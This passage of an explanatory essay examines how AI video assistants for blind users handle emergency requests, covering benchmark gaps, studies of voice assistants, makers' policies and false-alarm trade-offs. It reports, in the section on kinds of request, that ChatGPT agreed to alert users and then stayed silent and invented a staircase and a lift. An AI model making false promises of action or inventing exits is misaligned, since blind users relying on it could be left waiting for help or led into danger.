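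This is a strong argument against withholding a doubtful answer, but it doesn't justify presenting that answer as certain, because people can't choose to take a risk they don't know about. The argument is also weaker when other people could get hurt, such as a driver who swerves to avoid someone in the road.

A hedged answer often serves both aims. If "probably 200 milligrams, but part of the label is hidden" leads the user to check with a pharmacist, the harm from a mistake might fall from 10 to 2, and the minimum confidence for answering from 89% to 60%. This works only if the user notices the doubt and has some way to check.

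Users could also set how cautious the assistant is for low-stakes tasks, or ask for its best guess after a refusal. The assistant should then give the guess and the evidence for it: "I can't read the name, but the tin is red and has a picture of a tomato."

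## What should an assistant do when asked for emergency help?

An assistant should first connect the user to someone who can send help or, if it can't, say so immediately. It should describe the scene only after that, unless the user needs the description to get out of danger. Most makers of video assistants tell people to call the emergency services themselves. Nobody appears to have tested how these assistants respond to a blind person in trouble.

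### Three kinds of request

Suppose the man looking for his keys trips over a chair, can't get up, and says "Call an ambulance". An assistant that only describes video should tell him at once that it can't make calls, so that he can try another way to get help. It can then read out a house number or street sign for him to pass on to the emergency operator.

Describing the chair would waste his time, but implying that help is coming would be worse, because he might lie there waiting for an ambulance that nobody has called. This is a reasonable worry because, in Chang and colleagues' study of live video, ChatGPT agreed to alert people when something came into view and then stayed silent.

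A user who asks "Where's the exit? I smell smoke" has little time to check the answer. The assistant can report a door or exit sign in view, but it can't smell the smoke or see what is behind the door. The main risk is that it invents an exit, just as ChatGPT invented a staircase behind one participant and a lift behind a wooden door. If the video shows no exit, the assistant should say so. The user is then probably better off leaving the way they came in than following a guess.

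A man who says "Help me" might be on the floor, or he might be unable to find the tin opener. The video may not show which, since a dropped phone films the same ceiling whether or not its owner fell too. His tone of voice might reveal it, but current voice systems tend to act on the words alone, even those that can recognise distress when asked about it directly.

When a user says "help me", the assistant should first ask, "Are you hurt or in danger?" The question takes two or three seconds to say and would separate most emergencies from everyday requests. An assistant that treats every request the same way will either describe the surroundings to injured people or send ambulances to people who need help finding a tin opener.

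### Why benchmarks don't cover this

A model's EgoBlind score doesn't measure how it would respond to "Call an ambulance". When Xiao and colleagues built the dataset, they removed questions that had nothing to do with the picture, such as "How heavy is this box?" They don't mention removing any calls for help, but the same rule would have excluded them. They had also instructed GPT-4o to write only questions that the visible scene could answer. The closest question in EgoBlind asks whether there is anyone nearby to ask for directions, which would be worth asking in an emergency but is still about the picture.

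VIEW-QA, an earlier dataset, has a similar gap. *Video Question Answering for People with Visual Impairments* (Song, Joo and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,030 videos recorded by an actor who played a visually impaired person and wore a camera that films in all directions. Annotators wrote 4,120 questions about the videos, in five categories. One category is safety, but it covers hazards in the surroundings, and the researchers describe no requests for action. The reference answers average 3.2 words, about the length of "on your left", which is too short for a reply to someone who is hurt.

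The camera is more relevant to emergencies than the questions are. With a phone, a user has to turn round to find an exit behind them, and the assistant has to keep track of the turn. A camera that films in all directions would already show the exit.

Researchers could test how models handle out-of-scope requests with fairly little effort by adding calls for help to existing clips. They would need to record whether each response contained a statement that the model couldn't act, a promise to act, or only a description of the scene. A single accuracy score would not distinguish a useless description from a false promise.

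### Tests of voice assistants in medical emergencies

Researchers have been testing how voice assistants without a camera respond to emergencies for about ten years. In a 2016 study covered in AJMC's *Big gaps in smartphone responses to mental, physical health questions*, Siri generally responded to "I am having a heart attack" by referring the user to emergency services and nearby medical facilities. It did the same for "My foot hurts", so it recognised both as health problems but did not distinguish between them by urgency. None of the assistants in the study recognised "I am being abused".

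Researchers asked Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant about first aid. According to The Star's *If you feel you can’t breathe, don’t expect virtual assistants to call* (2020), the answers were often inaccurate even when the assistant had recognized the question.

A 2023 study tested the same four assistants with questions about CPR. Nearly half of the replies were unrelated to it, and some were about a film called *CPR* or about Colorado Public Radio. According to Mass General Brigham's *Study finds limitations to CPR directions given by artificial intelligence voice assistants*, only 28% suggested calling the emergency services, and 12% gave spoken instructions. There were only 32 replies, so 28% is nine replies and 12% is about four. Adam Landman, one of the researchers, told Euronews (2023) that people can't keep using a phone while giving CPR, because chest compressions work best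 with two hands. Some of the assistants just sent users to a web page, which gives blind people a further reason to need spoken instructions.

ChatGPT gave the most relevant answers in that study, although the researchers typed their questions to it. Those assistants are now mostly outdated, but newer systems also have problems. In February 2026, a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's tool for medical questions, based on 960 interactions. The tool did well in clear-cut emergencies but missed more than half of the emergency cases overall, according to *ChatGPT Health Missed More Than Half of Emergency Cases*. It also showed suicide-crisis alerts more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than in high-risk ones.

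That study tested whether the tool could assess how urgent a case was. Someone who says "Call an ambulance" has already made that judgement. Given how often the tool got the urgency wrong, an assistant has no good grounds for questioning the user's decision or asking about symptoms before it helps them call.

*GPT-Live*, OpenAI's safety report on its newest voice models, also leaves out physical emergencies, such as a user being injured or trapped. It gives results in six areas, including self-harm and mental health. On self-harm, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.96, while the older Advanced voice models, which blind people still need for live video, scored 0.89. The difference in ordinary use is probably smaller, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that the older models handled poorly.

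### What the makers offer

Under Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* (2026), users agree not to rely on Be My AI in an emergency and should call 911, 112 or their local number instead. The terms urge anyone who relies on it anyway to have a person review the AI's answer, but they rule out emergency use of the whole service, including its human volunteers. Be My Eyes' *Community guidelines* list emergency use among the violations to report, alongside bullying and requests for money.

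There are sensible reasons for this rule, since a volunteer may have no emergency training and may not know where the caller is. But a volunteer could read out a door number while the caller waits for an ambulance, and the rule might discourage people from asking. According to Meta's *How to call a volunteer using Be My Eyes on AI glasses*, the feature works on all of the company's AI glasses, so some users can easily call a sighted person but aren't supposed to when they need help most.

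Aira's pilot with Google DeepMind has the strongest link to a person. According to Aira's *Introducing Project Astra*, a human interpreter monitors every AI session and can step in if something goes wrong. This monitoring is expensive. Under Aira's *Project Astra Trusted Tester Terms of Service*, the pilot is open only to people in the US, and free minutes depend on staffing and call volumes. Aira doesn't explain what the interpreter would do in an emergency. The AI can't use the phone's GPS, although Aira checks testers' locations to confirm they are in the US.

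Aira's *Our Terms of Service* (2021) says that an agent, whether a person or a bot, will never tell users that a situation is safe, because the agent isn't there with them. The agent can still tell them the colour of a traffic light. By the same reasoning, an assistant asked about the exit could report "an exit sign above the door on your left" without claiming that the way out is clear.

OpenAI has built more for mental health crises than for accidents. Its *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes links to local helplines for people in emotional distress, but advises anyone with a medical emergency to call a service such as 911. The Trusted Contact feature can notify someone the user has chosen. According to *Chatgpt trusted contact emergency self harm notification*, a repost of an article from The Verge, it applies when a user talks about self-harm, and trained staff review the conversation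 before any message is sent. That delay may be acceptable to avoid a false alarm about suicide, but it would be a serious drawback for someone who is bleeding.

OpenAI doesn't mention emergency calls in its guide to ChatGPT's voice modes. The newest mode, Live, can use connected apps, but if an action needs approval, the user has to give it on the screen rather than by voice. Even if someone built an app that could call for help, a blind person whose phone had landed out of reach might be unable to approve the call.

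Phones and smart speakers offer more emergency help. A Pixel phone can contact emergency services automatically in some countries and with certain carriers, according to Google's *Get help in an emergency using your Pixel phone*. Google doesn't present the phone's emergency features as part of Gemini Live. The call may fail if the network is weak or the phone is already on another call, according to an older version of Google's help page.

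Alexa Emergency Assist is the closest thing to a complete system, though it doesn't describe video. When a user says "Call for help", Alexa connects them to a trained agent, who can request the police, the fire service or an ambulance (Amazon, *Call Urgent Response with Alexa Emergency Assist*). Someone who can't speak can start the call by text. Users can store medical conditions and gate codes for the responders in advance (Amazon, *What is Alexa Emergency Assist?*). A blind person can check by ear that the connection works before an emergency, by saying "Alexa, test the emergency helpline" (Amazon, *Urgent Response FAQs*).

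| Service | Emergency call | Location | Link to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be My Eyes | Users must call themselves | No mention in the terms of sharing it with responders | Volunteers, but not for emergencies |
| Aira's AI pilot | No mention | The AI can't use GPS | An interpreter monitors every session |
| ChatGPT | Users must call themselves | No mention in the voice guide | Helplines for emotional distress |
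| Pixel phone | Yes, in some countries | Can go to emergency contacts | Emergency services and the user's contacts |
| Alexa Emergency Assist | Not to 911 by default | Home address, or last known location if sharing is on | An agent who can request an ambulance |

### Warnings that users never hear

A company's warning about these limits can fail to reach blind users. When Chang and colleagues opened ChatGPT's video mode, it showed a warning against using it for live navigation or for decisions that could affect health or safety. The warning disappeared quickly, and screen readers couldn't read it. OpenAI may have fixed this since the study.

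Be My Eyes made its 2026 terms easier to use with a screen reader, for example by putting asterisks around bold passages so that people can tell which words matter most. This helps, but few people will remember the terms in an emergency. The assistant should explain its limits during setup and again when the user asks for emergency help.

### Calling at once or asking first

An assistant that can place calls has to weigh how harmful each kind of mistake would be, as it does when deciding whether to answer a question. If missing an emergency is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the assistant should call whenever the chance of a real emergency is above about 1%. When someone clearly says "Call an ambulance", the chance is well above that, even allowing for jokes and misheard words.

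An assistant that listens for trouble without being asked is in a very different position. In *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection*, Sharma, Ahuja and colleagues (2026) describe a phone system they built to listen all day for screams and crying. It had high detection rates, with a burden they compare to about one Facebook post every three to four hours. If that means one false alarm every three to four hours, a user would get six to eight a day.

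Suppose 1,000 people use such a system, each has seven false alarms a day, and one day the system also detects one real emergency. It would raise 7,001 alarms that day, and automatically calling the emergency services for each one would overwhelm them. The chance that any given alarm was real would be about 0.014%, far below the 1% threshold.

If the assistant asks before calling and users cancel 95% of the false alarms, 350 false alarms remain, and about 0.3% of the remaining alarms are real. If they cancel 99%, 70 remain, and the share rises to 1.4%, just enough to justify calling. But the assistant can't treat silence as a "no", because the person who most needs an ambulance may be unable to answer. Some false calls are therefore unavoidable, since users may also not answer because they left the phone in a coat pocket.

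For a spoken request, the best compromise is probably a short countdown that the user can cancel by voice, such as "Calling 112. Say stop to cancel." An injured person then doesn't have to do anything more, and someone who was joking has a few seconds to stop the call. If the assistant only detects sounds or a sudden fall, it should ask whether the user is hurt, and developers should measure how often false alarms go unanswered before they let it call.

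There is also a case for leaving the decision with the user. Someone who falls may want a neighbour instead of an ambulance. An unwanted ambulance can mean a bill and strangers in the house, and it can keep the crew from helping someone else. The countdown leaves that decision with the user, provided they can also choose in advance whom to call.

### A possible sequence of replies

The following sequence is inferred from the evidence above, and nobody appears to have tested it. Developers would need to try it with blind people and emergency operators before relying on it.

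1. **Find out what kind of help the user needs.** "Call an ambulance" needs no question. After "help me", the assistant asks, "Are you hurt or in danger?" If there is no answer, it asks once more and then treats the request as an emergency.
2. **Call, or admit that it can't.** If it can place calls, it starts the countdown. If it can't, it replies, "I can't make calls. Use your phone's emergency shortcut now." That takes about four seconds. The user should have learned and tested the shortcut during set-up.
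3. **Report only what has happened.** "I'm calling" is true once the phone is dialling. "Help is on the way" is true only after an operator confirms it. If the call fails, the user needs to know immediately.
4. **Help the operator find the user.** The assistant shares the phone's location if it can and reads out any address or sign in view.
5. **Describe what matters for safety.** This might be broken glass beside the user or a person nearby who could help. The assistant should leave out encouragement such as "You're doing great".

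The fourth step matters because operators don't always receive an exact location. Verizon's *E911 compliance FAQs* list buildings, terrain and weather among the things that can interfere, and note that operators in some areas still rely on the caller's description. A blind person in an unfamiliar place may have little to describe. One of Chang and colleagues' participants asked ChatGPT what he could mention to a driver coming to collect him, and it suggested any pillars or columns around him, when it needed to tell him whether there were any.

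Passing the user to a person doesn't solve this by itself. Sorenson's *911 Advisory*, written for deaf people who make calls through a sign language interpreter, warns that the company may not be able to get a caller's location if the caller can't give the interpreter an address. An assistant that hands over a call should therefore give the operator the user's location, the user's own words and the fact that the user is blind, so that the operator doesn't ask them to look for a landmark.

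If there is smoke, getting out takes priority over calling for help. The assistant's first reply should be about the exit: "There's an exit sign above a door, ahead and to your left. I can't tell whether the way is clear." If no exit is in view, it should say, "I can't see an exit. If you know the way you came in, try that." The assistant can place the call while the user is moving, but it should speak only to report something urgent, because the user may be listening for alarms, voices and footsteps.
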